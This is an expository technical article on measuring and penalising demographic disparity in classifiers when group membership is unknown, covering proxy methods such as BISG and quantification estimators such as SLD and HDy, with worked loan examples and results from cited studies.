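# Training for accuracy and group fairness when sensitive attributes are unknown

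## Background: fairness penalties and missing group data

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Training adjusts its parameters to make the loss, a numerical measure of its mistakes, as small as possible. A classifier with a low overall loss can still treat men and women, or Black and white applicants, very unequally. One family of methods therefore adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the gap between groups, so that training reduces both mistakes and unfairness. Computing that penalty requires a record of who belongs to which group. Many organisations have no such record, so researchers have estimated the gap and used the estimate in training.

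### Measuring the gap

In this example, a bank uses a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups the model should treat fairly. Here it has two values, group 1 and group 0. The invented counts below cover 600 applicants, and we optimistically assume the bank knows who would repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
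|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 120 | 300 |
| Would repay and approved | 90 (75%) | 270 (90%) |
| Would default | 80 | 100 |
| Would default and approved | 20 (25%) | 30 (30%) |
| All approved | 110 (55%) | 300 (75%) |

Demographic disparity is the acceptance rate of one group minus that of the other. Here it is 55% minus 75%, or −20 percentage points. True positive rate disparity is the same difference among people who would repay, which is −15 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires both groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates (the approval rates among people who would default). The bank meets neither requirement, though its false positive rates differ by only 5 points.

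These measures can give conflicting results. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly the people who repay, 60% of group 1 and 75% of group 0. It would satisfy equalized odds but have a demographic disparity of −15 points. Hardt and colleagues see this as a flaw in demographic parity, which requires zero disparity. They add that a bank could achieve parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

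A practical advantage of demographic disparity is that it can be computed without knowing outcomes. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, limited their experiments to demographic disparity for this reason. Every figure in the table is a true gap, computed with people's real groups. An estimated gap is the same quantity computed without them.

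### The mixed loss and its constrained form

Suppose first that the groups are known. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives to an applicant with features $x$; let $y$ be the outcome, $s$ the group and $\ell$ the loss on a single prediction. A mixed loss adds the average prediction loss to a weighted measure of unfairness:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\Delta(\theta)^2$$

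$$\Delta(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1}f_\theta(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0}f_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $\lambda$, the fairness weight, sets how much unfairness counts against prediction error. The gap $\Delta$ compares average scores because an approval flips abruptly at a threshold, and gradient-based training requires a quantity that changes smoothly. For true positive rate disparity, both averages include only people with $y=1$. Squaring penalizes large gaps disproportionately, so a gap of 0.20 adds $0.04\lambda$ to the loss, while a gap of 0.10 adds $0.01\lambda$. The penalty's gradient is $2\lambda\Delta\nabla\Delta$, so its effect on the parameters is proportional to the measured gap, and the gap's sign determines its direction. Any error in measuring the gap therefore directly affects the training step.

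Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, added an early fairness penalty to logistic regression. For people with the same outcome, the penalty measured the absolute or squared difference between the groups' average distances from the decision boundary. Because distance only approximates error rates, they trained models with many penalty weights and chose among them by their actual errors. On data about criminal risk, credit, lending and college admissions, they removed almost all of the gap in error rates between groups with a modest loss of accuracy.

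They also gave a small example of why the penalty belongs in training rather than in a later correction. The two outcomes are equally common, group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, and one other feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only group membership, so it is right in 90% of cases but as unfair as possible. Correcting its decisions afterwards to make them fair leaves them no more accurate than a coin toss, because the classifier did not use the other feature. Training with a large enough penalty makes the classifier use that feature instead, and it is then fair and right in 80% of cases. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) is a more recent example of the same design. It adds penalties on true positive rate disparity to a logistic regression, with a separate weight for each group.

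The alternative is to fix the largest tolerable gap, $\alpha$, in advance:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\Delta(\theta)|\le\alpha$$

A Lagrange multiplier links the two forms. The condition $|\Delta|\le\alpha$ is the same as $\Delta^2\le\alpha^2$, so one can add $\lambda(\Delta^2-\alpha^2)$ to the prediction loss, minimise over $\theta$ and maximise over $\lambda\ge 0$. At any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\alpha^2$ is a constant, and the rest is the mixed loss. The multiplier is thus a fairness weight that the training procedure sets. In the scheme that *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes, the multiplier rises while the model violates the limit and falls when $|\Delta|$ is below it.

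If the prediction loss and the squared gap are both convex (bowl-shaped) in $\theta$, the constrained solution also minimises the mixed loss when $\lambda$ is fixed at the right multiplier. Bechavod and Ligett's set-up meets this condition, but neural networks generally do not. Ramirez and colleagues give a non-convex example in which no fixed weight gives the right answer. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. But if $\sin x$ is added to the loss with a fixed weight below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the constraint. With a weight above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary.

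They also object that a penalty weight makes developers less accountable. A limit of two percentage points is a claim that outsiders can check, whereas $\lambda=5$ doesn't commit the developer to any particular gap. They concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. The problem is worse without group records, because $\alpha$ then limits only the estimated gap.

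### Why the group data is missing

Most research on such penalties and constraints has assumed a single sensitive attribute that the developer knows, as Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) observe in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*. The law is one reason the developer may not know it. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as home mortgages, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The European Union's data protection regulation restricts collecting data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Companies also avoid asking where the law allows it, because they habitually collect as little personal data as possible or fear bad publicity, as Fabris and colleagues report. People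 also decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gives the example of job applicants who withhold their sex, for fear of discrimination, when they apply to fields that the other sex dominates.

A model that never sees race can still discriminate by race. Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness" because of redundant encodings, meaning that other features allow a model to reconstruct the attribute. For example, a lender that deletes the race column but keeps addresses still leaves the model much of the information about race. Wang and colleagues use the similar phrase "fairness under unawareness" for deliberately omitting the attribute, while Fabris and colleagues use it for measuring fairness when the attribute is unknown. Redundant encodings also make it possible for an auditor to estimate group membership from the remaining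 features.

### Three datasets

Estimation requires some real group records. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) separates research with limited or noisy group data from research with none. The usual setup for limited data, in the notation of Fabris and colleagues, involves three datasets.

$D_1$, the large training set, contains features and outcomes, such as past applications and repayments, but not the sensitive attribute. $D_2$, the small auxiliary set, contains features and the sensitive attribute, but need not contain outcomes. It might come from interviews, a voluntary customer survey, or data gathered for another purpose. $D_3$ contains only the features of the people to whom the bank will apply the model.

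Fabris and colleagues wanted to audit a finished classifier, so they estimated its gap on $D_3$. A developer who wants to train a classifier to reduce the gap has to estimate it on $D_1$ each time the classifier changes. Both estimates apply what someone learned on $D_2$ to other people, and the people who volunteer their race in a survey may differ from those who apply for loans. Estimating true positive rate disparity also requires outcomes, and a bank has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted.

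### Predicting groups from names and addresses

A group predictor is a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from other information. For each person, it outputs a membership probability, $b$, the probability that the person belongs to the group in question. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the people given a probability of 0.7 belong to the group. A developer can fit a group predictor to $D_2$ with logistic regression, or use one that others have built from public records.

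For race and ethnicity in the United States, the standard borrowed predictor is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on how the bearers of a surname divide among six racial and ethnic categories. It then adjusts those shares by location, using the fraction of each category's national population that lives in the person's area:

$$b_r=\frac{p(r\mid\text{surname})\;q(\text{area}\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}p(r'\mid\text{surname})\;q(\text{area}\mid r')}$$

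The CFPB gives the example of a person named Smith in California. Of all Americans named Smith, 22.22% are Black, and 6.03% of Black American adults live in California. The product of these shares is about 0.0134. The corresponding products for all six racial and ethnic categories add up to about 0.0806, and dividing 0.0134 by this sum gives a 16.61% probability that the person is Black. This is lower than 22% because California has a smaller share of the country's Black population than of its total population. In practice, the bureau uses much smaller areas than states, down to the census block group.

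Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if surname and place of residence are independent within each racial group. The CFPB gives an example where this fails: a neighbourhood that attracts Black people named Jones more than it attracts Black people in general or people named Jones in general. A variant that adds first names needs the stronger assumption that first name, surname and location are mutually independent within each group (*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, 2026).

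Mortgage lenders do record race, so the CFPB could test BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications. For a randomly chosen pair of applicants, one Black and one not, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black about 95% of the time. The figure for American Indians and Alaska Natives was 68%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

BISG ranked applicants well, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. Of the 1,680 applicants given a 50% to 60% probability of being Black, only 736 (44%) had reported being Black. Summing the probabilities over all applicants gave an estimated Black share of 7.5%, compared with a reported 6.2%. The CFPB says this is probably because BISG uses census figures for the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. Converting the probabilities into firm labels does not fix the problem and can make the estimates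 worse. For example, counting only applicants with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic gives a total of 8,314, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic.

### From measuring to training

Fabris and colleagues studied how to measure fairness when group data is missing. They argued that an auditor only needs to know what share of accepted applicants and what share of rejected applicants belong to a group, not which individuals do. The auditor can estimate both shares with a quantifier, a method for estimating group shares that does not have to classify each person correctly, and then use them to calculate the demographic disparity.

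In their conclusion they also suggested that developers could optimise mixed losses without knowing the sensitive attribute, with quantifiers "providing fairness estimates at each iteration". They did not test this. The closest they came was auditing a decision tree built with fairness in mind, whose average disparity was 0.017, against 0.158 for an ordinary logistic regression. The better quantifiers measured the tree's disparity with low error too, which is encouraging, but the tree was trained without their estimates.

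In another of their experiments, two of their strongest methods worked well only with a pair of quantifiers, one fitted to the accepted part of $D_2$ and one to the rejected part. With a single quantifier for both parts, the methods' corrections could make the estimate worse than simply classifying people and counting. This suggests a difficulty for training, because the pair needs refitting whenever the classifier changes, which happens at every training step.

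## Estimating the gap between groups without knowing who is in them

An auditor can estimate the demographic disparity of a finished classifier from the decision on each applicant, $a_i$, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and the probability $b_i$ that the applicant belongs to group 1. There are several ways to combine these values, and they can give very different estimates on the same data.

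### Assigning groups or weighting by probability

The threshold estimator turns each probability into a group label. The auditor picks a threshold $q$ of at least 0.5, assigns an applicant to group 1 if $b_i>q$ and to group 0 if $1-b_i>q$, and drops everyone else. The auditor then computes each group's acceptance rate as the fraction of its assigned members whom the bank approved.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed a weighted estimator that keeps everyone and divides each person between the groups:

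$$\hat\mu^{W}(1)=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,a_i}{\sum_i b_i},\qquad \hat\mu^{W}(0)=\frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)\,a_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}$$

An approved applicant with $b=0.7$ counts as 0.7 of an approval for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0. The estimated gap is $\hat\mu^{W}(1)-\hat\mu^{W}(0)$.

An example from the same paper shows how much labels can distort the estimate. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group 0 and 30 from group 1, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it accepts 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 0, a true gap of −40 points. If the group predictor uses only addresses, a threshold of 0.5 labels all the rich residents group 0 and all the poor residents group 1, giving an estimated gap of −100 points. The weighted estimator assigns 30% of the approvals in the rich neighbourhood to group 1 and the rest to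 group 0, which gives the correct gap of −40 points.

The weighted estimator can also be wrong. In a second example, the lender favours group 1 within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 0 in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 in the poor one. Group 0 still has a higher overall approval rate, 55% against 45%, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. The true gap is −10 points, but the threshold estimator gives −46 and the weighted estimator gives about −18.

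Chen and colleagues derived the weighted estimator's error in large samples, assuming that the membership probabilities themselves are correct:

$$\hat\mu^{W}(1)-\mu(1)\;\to\;-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,a\mid z)\big]}{\Pr(s=1)}$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is group 1's true acceptance rate, $s$ is a person's real group, and $z$ is the information that the group predictor uses, such as an address. The covariance measures how group membership and approval vary together among people with the same $z$. If those people have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right. This condition holds when the decision comes from a classifier and the group predictor uses all of its features, because people with identical features then get identical decisions.

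The threshold estimator has a second source of error, which Chen and colleagues found in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants had reported their race, and the group predictor was the racial make-up of their census tract. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 all exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and higher thresholds exaggerated them more. A threshold of 0.9 excluded 63% of applicants. The Black applicants who remained lived in heavily Black tracts, where Black applicants were accepted less often than elsewhere. This may explain earlier findings that BISG overstates disparities. Those findings were controversial because a BISG analysis had supported a $98 million fine against a car lender.

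A threshold of 0.5 gave the best estimates, but only because two opposing errors partly cancelled, which might not happen in other data. The weighted estimator understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher acceptance rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. This error is easier to reason about, because an auditor who knows which group has the higher acceptance rate among neighbours also knows the direction of the error.

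### From group shares to acceptance rates

Fabris and colleagues showed that both estimators belong to a larger family. Let $\pi$ be the overall acceptance rate, which the bank knows, and let $p_A$ and $p_R$ be group 1's shares of the accepted and rejected applicants. Bayes' theorem turns these shares into acceptance rates:

$$\mu(1)=\frac{p_A\,\pi}{p_A\,\pi+p_R\,(1-\pi)},\qquad \mu(0)=\frac{(1-p_A)\,\pi}{(1-p_A)\,\pi+(1-p_R)(1-\pi)}$$

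The numerator of $\mu(1)$ is the fraction of all applicants who belong to group 1 and were successful, and the denominator is the fraction who belong to group 1. The only unknowns are $p_A$ and $p_R$, which the auditor estimates with a quantifier.

The same approach works for true positive rates if the bank knows who would repay:

$$\Pr(a=1\mid s=1,y=1)=\frac{\Pr(s=1\mid y=1,a=1)}{\Pr(s=1\mid y=1)}\cdot\Pr(a=1\mid y=1)$$

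The auditor then needs group 1's share of the accepted people who would repay, and its share of all the people who would repay. Fabris and colleagues proved this but did not test it.

In their procedure for estimating demographic disparity, the auditor runs the classifier on the auxiliary set $D_2$ and divides it into accepted and rejected people. The auditor then fits one quantifier to each part, applies them to the accepted and rejected people in $D_3$, and puts the two estimated shares into the formula. Because the formula becomes unstable when a group is almost absent, they also pull each estimated share slightly towards the share in $D_2$, as if each part of $D_3$ contained one extra person with $D_2$'s average composition.

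### Counting, and correcting the count

The simplest quantifier, classify-and-count, labels each person and reports the fraction labeled group 1. Its probabilistic form reports the average of the $b_i$ instead.

These two quantifiers reproduce the earlier estimators. With $n$ applicants, the probabilistic form makes $p_A\,\pi$ equal to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i a_i$ and the denominator of $\mu(1)$ equal to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i$. Their ratio is the weighted estimator. Replacing each $b_i$ with a label of 0 or 1 gives the threshold estimator, provided the threshold is 0.5 and no applicant is dropped.

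Classify-and-count inherits the mistakes of the group predictor. Suppose that a bank accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants, and that its predictor flags 24% of the accepted applicants and 38% of the rejected ones as group 1. The predictor has a true positive rate of 0.8, meaning that it flags 80% of real members, and a false positive rate of 0.1, meaning that it also flags 10% of everyone else. If $p$ is the real share of group 1 in some set of people, the flagged share is

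$$c=\mathrm{tpr}\cdot p+\mathrm{fpr}\cdot(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives the adjusted count:

$$\hat p=\frac{c-\mathrm{fpr}}{\mathrm{tpr}-\mathrm{fpr}}$$

Among the accepted applicants this is $(0.24-0.1)/0.7$, or 20%. Among the rejected it is $(0.38-0.1)/0.7$, or 40%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count, group 1 | 96 | 228 | 29.6% |
| Raw count, group 0 | 304 | 372 | 45.0% |
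| Adjusted count, group 1 | 80 | 240 | 25.0% |
| Adjusted count, group 0 | 320 | 360 | 47.1% |

The raw counts give a gap of about −0.15, and the adjusted counts give about −0.22. In practice, the auditor estimates the predictor's two error rates on $D_2$ by cross-validation.

### Why raw counts understate some gaps and exaggerate others

In the bank example, raw counting makes the groups look more alike than they are. Of the 324 people the predictor flags, 68 belong to group 0, and their higher acceptance rate raises the average for the flagged people. Of the 676 it does not flag, 64 belong to group 1 and lower the average for the unflagged people.

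*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved that mixing of this kind shrinks the gap to $1-\alpha-\beta$ times its true size. Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of people labelled group 1 who belong to group 0, and $\beta$ is the fraction labelled group 0 who belong to group 1. In the example these are 21% and 9%, so the true gap of −0.22 shrinks to about 0.70 × −0.22 = −0.15. The result requires mislabelled people to be typical of their real group. The bank's predictor meets this condition, since its error rates are the same among accepted and rejected applicants.

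The two neighbourhoods violate this condition. The predictor flags nobody in the rich neighbourhood, where everyone gets a loan, and everybody in the poor one, where nobody does. The group 1 members it mislabels are exactly those who get loans, so its mistakes widen the measured gap in acceptance rates. The mortgage data show a milder form of the same pattern, because neighbourhood is related to both race and income.

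Adjusting the count does not help here. Among the accepted residents, the predictor's true and false positive rates are both zero, so the formula divides by zero. With the combined rates for both neighbourhoods (0.7 and 0.3), the formula gives group 1 a share of −75% among the accepted and 175% among the rejected. Limiting these shares to between 0% and 100% gives the same wrong answer as before, −100 points.

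The weighted estimator gave the exact gap in the neighbourhood example, but it is inaccurate in the bank example. Suppose the bank assigns each flagged applicant a 0.79 probability of being in group 1 and each unflagged applicant a probability of 0.095, matching the true frequencies. These probabilities are calibrated over all 1,000 applicants, but the estimated gap is only about −0.11, half the true gap.

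### Probabilistic adjustment, SLD and HDy

Three other quantifiers use the probabilities more fully. The probabilistic adjusted count applies the same correction to the average of the $b_i$. It replaces the true positive rate with the average probability among members of group 1 in $D_2$, and the false positive rate with the average among non-members.

SLD, which takes its name from the initials of its proposers, revises every person's probability repeatedly. It starts with group 1's share in $D_2$, $p^{(0)}$, and at each step $t$ calculates

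$$b_i^{(t)}=\frac{\frac{p^{(t-1)}}{p^{(0)}}\,b_i}{\frac{p^{(t-1)}}{p^{(0)}}\,b_i+\frac{1-p^{(t-1)}}{1-p^{(0)}}\,(1-b_i)},\qquad p^{(t)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i^{(t)}$$

where $n$ is now the number of people in the set whose share the auditor wants. If half of $D_2$ belongs to group 1 but the current estimate for the new people is 20%, a person with an original probability of 0.7 drops to about 0.37. The revised probabilities give a new estimate of the share, which changes the probabilities again. Fabris and colleagues stopped when the share moved by less than 0.0001.

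HDy compares whole distributions of probabilities. The auditor holds back part of $D_2$ and makes one histogram of the $b_i$ for members of group 1, $V^1$, and another for non-members, $V^0$. HDy then looks for the mixture of the two that most resembles the histogram $U$ of the new people:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\sqrt{\sum_j\Big(\sqrt{(1-\alpha)V^0_j+\alpha V^1_j}-\sqrt{U_j}\Big)^2}$$

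The subscript $j$ indexes the bars of the histogram, each of which represents a fraction of people. The search minimises the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Because the answer can depend on the number of bars, Fabris and colleagues repeated the search with 10 to 110 bars and took the median.

### What each method assumes

The best method depends on how the people in the auxiliary set differ from those the auditor wants to study. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of difference, or shift.

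Under prior probability shift, the groups' shares change but the distribution of features within each group stays the same. For example, a voluntary survey might reach too few women, while the women who answer are typical of female applicants. The predictor's true and false positive rates are then the same for the survey and the applicants, so the adjusted count becomes exact as the samples grow, as do the probabilistic adjusted count and SLD. The weighted estimator does not, because a predictor calibrated for one share of women is generally not calibrated for another.

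Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with any given features are as likely as before to belong to the group. For example, a survey may over-represent one city but describe each of its neighbourhoods accurately. The weighted estimator is the natural choice here because the membership probabilities remain correct, while the error rates used in the adjusted count may change. The weighted estimator still needs an auxiliary set that covers every kind of person. If the survey reached hardly anyone over 70, the predictor may have learned the wrong probabilities for older applicants.

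The weighted estimator suits the neighbourhood example because, once the address is known, the decision doesn't help predict the person's group. The adjusted count suits the bank example, where the predictor's errors are unrelated to the decision among people whose real group is the same.

González and colleagues simulated the main types of shift and found that many quantifiers that handle prior probability shift fail under other types. No method they tried was robust to every type. They also point out that auditors can rarely verify that the members of a group look the same in both datasets.

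### Accuracy on three datasets

Fabris and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets, making more than 700,000 estimates of demographic disparity. Adult contains US survey records on 45,222 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute and high income as the outcome to predict. COMPAS covers 5,278 defendants in Florida, with race as the attribute and reoffending as the outcome. CreditCard covers 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank, with sex as the attribute and default as the outcome. They split each dataset into equal thirds, $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$, and used logistic regression for both the audited classifier and the group predictor.

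They then disturbed the data in five ways:

- **Shifted test set:** They varied group 1's share of the accepted or the rejected people in $D_3$ across the whole range from 0% to 100%. On Adult, this moved the true gap to anywhere between −0.7 and 0.9, compared with about 0.3 in $D_2$.
- **Shifted auxiliary set:** They varied the same shares in $D_2$ from 10% to 90% and cut $D_2$ to 1,000 people.
- **Small auxiliary set:** They reduced $D_2$ in steps, to as few as 1,000 people, without changing its composition.
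- **Resampled training set:** They strengthened or weakened the link between group and outcome in $D_1$ by choosing which people to include. This changed the classifier, and therefore its gap, but left $D_2$ and $D_3$ alike.
- **Flipped outcomes:** They created a similar link by changing some people's recorded outcomes in $D_1$.

The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimated and the true gap. An error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points. The last column is a baseline that assumes the shares of group 1 among accepted and rejected people are the same as in $D_2$.

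| | Raw count | Weighted | Adjusted count | Prob. adjusted | SLD | HDy | $D_2$ shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shifted test set** | | | | | | | |
| Adult | 0.382 | 0.299 | 0.103 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.110 | 0.397 |
| COMPAS | 0.541 | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.267 | 0.349 |
| CreditCard | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.341 | 0.259 | 0.190 | 0.251 | 0.334 |
| **Shifted auxiliary set** | | | | | | | |
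| Adult | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.219 | 0.295 |
| COMPAS | 0.498 | 0.264 | 0.469 | 0.338 | 0.160 | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| CreditCard | 0.429 | 0.204 | 0.535 | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.222 | 0.210 |
| **Small auxiliary set** | | | | | | | |
| Adult | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 | 0.030 | 0.381 | 0.265 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| CreditCard | 0.177 | 0.016 | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.016 |
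| **Resampled training set** | | | | | | | |
| Adult | 0.112 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| COMPAS | 0.328 | 0.026 | 0.349 | 0.194 | 0.114 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CreditCard | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.011 |

Flipping outcomes gave almost the same results as resampling, with no average differing by more than 0.06.

When $D_2$ and $D_3$ were alike, the weighted estimator's average error was at most 3 percentage points, and often about 1. Its probabilities were well calibrated in these tests. But the baseline did equally well without a group predictor. If the auxiliary set represents the applicants, an auditor can run the classifier on it and calculate the gap from the recorded groups.

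The weighted estimator failed when the shares differed between $D_2$ and $D_3$, which is when a group predictor is more useful. On Adult with a shifted test set, its average error was 0.299, more than five times that of SLD, because its probabilities still reflected the shares in $D_2$. If men make up a larger share of the accepted people in $D_2$ than in $D_3$, the estimator assigns too many of the approvals in $D_3$ to men.

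The adjusted counts need plenty of data. With a shifted auxiliary set of 1,000 people, the adjusted count sometimes gave a gap of −1 or 1 on Adult, the most extreme values possible, when the true gap was 0.3. This is partly because an auditor has to estimate the predictor's error rates from very few members of the smaller group. A weak predictor increases the error, because the formula divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates. An error of 2 percentage points in the flagged share becomes about 3 points in the estimate if that difference is 0.7, and 20 points if it is 0.1.

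This may explain much of why every method did poorly under shift on CreditCard, where the bank's records contain less information about sex than Adult's do. SLD was the most accurate, but its average error with a shifted test set was 0.190, almost as large as the 20-point gap between the groups in the loan example at the start. It came within 0.1 of the truth only a third of the time, compared with 85% on Adult. With a shifted auxiliary set, the errors of both adjusted counts exceeded 0.5, so correcting for the shift was far worse than ignoring it.

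Fabris and colleagues recommend SLD, especially when auditors do not know how their data have shifted, but its advantage depends on the group predictor. When they replaced logistic regression with a support vector machine, SLD's error on CreditCard with a shifted auxiliary set rose from 0.171 to 0.445, while the weighted estimator's error stayed near 0.209. A support vector machine produces scores that need converting into probabilities, and SLD may be sensitive to flaws in that conversion.

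The design of the shift tests also gave the corrected methods an advantage. The experimenters changed the groups' shares by sampling at random within each group, so the members sampled remained typical of their group. This is prior probability shift, for which the adjusted counts and SLD have theoretical guarantees. In a real survey, people who volunteer their race or sex may differ from other members of their group, which could make the estimates worse.

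A further test applied the methods to the fairness-trained decision tree, whose training had used people's real groups to set the penalty for each prediction. With a shifted test set, the methods ranked much as before. Raw counting and the weighted estimator had sizeable biases, while SLD, HDy and both adjusted counts had low errors. Even low errors can exceed a small gap, though. SLD's average error for the ordinary classifier on Adult was 0.055, three times the tree's average gap of 0.017. A method with errors of that size can usually distinguish the tree's gap from the 0.158 of ordinary logistic regression, but not from a gap of 0.05.

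### Rankings and more than two groups

A search engine for recruiters ranks candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, and the sensitive attribute may have more than two values. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) extends quantification to this setting.

With several groups, the adjusted count becomes a system of equations. Let $\mathbf t$ list the average membership probability for each group among the search results, and let each column of the table $\mathbf M$ list the same averages among known members of one group. The unknown shares $\mathbf p$ should satisfy $\mathbf t=\mathbf M\mathbf p$, and the probabilistic adjusted count estimates them by minimising $|\mathbf t-\mathbf M\mathbf p|^2$. KDEy, a newer method, resembles HDy but uses smooth curves instead of histograms to fit the probabilities.

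Search results are also a selected sample. The women returned by a search for "engineer" are not typical of the women in the auxiliary set, so error rates from the whole set are wrong for them. Jaenich and colleagues therefore run the same search on a pool of people or documents whose groups they know, and calculate the correction from the top results, which the search engine has selected in the same way.

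They tested this on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles and 97 searches, with groups defined by the location, gender or age of an article's topic. Their unfairness measure compares the groups' shares in the top 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 results with their shares among all relevant articles, and gives more weight to the top of the ranking. With 10,000 labelled articles in the pool, the average errors in this measure were:

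| | Location | Gender | Age of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
| Shares in the labelled results | 0.188 | 0.305 | 0.213 |
| KDEy | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 |

KDEy had the lowest error for all three attributes. The probabilistic adjusted count was less reliable, and its error for age of topic (0.285) was larger than raw counting's. When the researchers merged the groups into two, KDEy still had the lowest errors, but its advantage over raw counting was no longer statistically significant. They did not provide confidence intervals for individual estimates or model possible differences between people who disclose their group and those who do not.

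The method was also fast. The group predictor stayed the same for every search, and only the correction changed. On a desktop computer, KDEy took an average of 1.6 milliseconds to learn a new correction and 6.4 milliseconds to make each estimate.

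## Putting the estimate into the loss

A developer who trains on an estimated gap may have to recompute it thousands of times, and must also calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter it. Both are easy with the weighted estimator, but the corrected methods that did better in audits are harder to use in training.

### The training loop

The developer first fits a group predictor on the auxiliary set $D_2$, applies it to everyone in the training set $D_1$, and stores the resulting probabilities $b_i$. Training then repeats these steps:

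1. Draw a batch of people from $D_1$ and predict a score $f_i=f_\theta(x_i)$ for each of them.
2. Estimate the gap from the scores and the stored probabilities:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i b_i f_i}{\sum_i b_i}-\frac{\sum_i(1-b_i)f_i}{\sum_i(1-b_i)}$$

3. Form the mixed loss by adding $\lambda\hat\Delta^2$ to the batch's average prediction loss.
4. Take the gradient of the mixed loss with respect to the parameters.
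5. Update the parameters with a small step against the gradient.
6. Refresh the estimator if it contains quantities that depend on the model's current decisions.

Standard software performs the fourth and fifth steps automatically. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) presents a library of fairness penalties for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, and its example of a complete training pass is about ten lines long. The penalty adds little computation for a large network, because both parts of the loss share the gradient calculation through the network. In their experiments, Buyl and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, so that the model could learn something before the penalty constrained it.

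The library accepts a probability of group membership in place of a recorded group. Buyl and colleagues mention that this is useful when another company's classifier has guessed people's gender, or when the data holder has blurred the records to protect privacy. Their experiments used recorded attributes, though, so they don't show how well training works with guessed ones.

### Scores in place of decisions

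The loop uses average scores instead of acceptance rates because a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change any decisions, so the derivative of an acceptance rate is zero almost everywhere.

This substitution would be exact if the bank approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score, so that a score of 0.7 gave a 70% chance of approval. A group's average score would then be its expected acceptance rate. Buyl and colleagues point out that organisations may in practice apply a fixed threshold to the scores, and the average score and the acceptance rate can then differ widely.

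Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.48. In group 0, 60% of people score 0.70 and the other 40% score 0.15, so the average is also 0.48. The penalty is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves 60% of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

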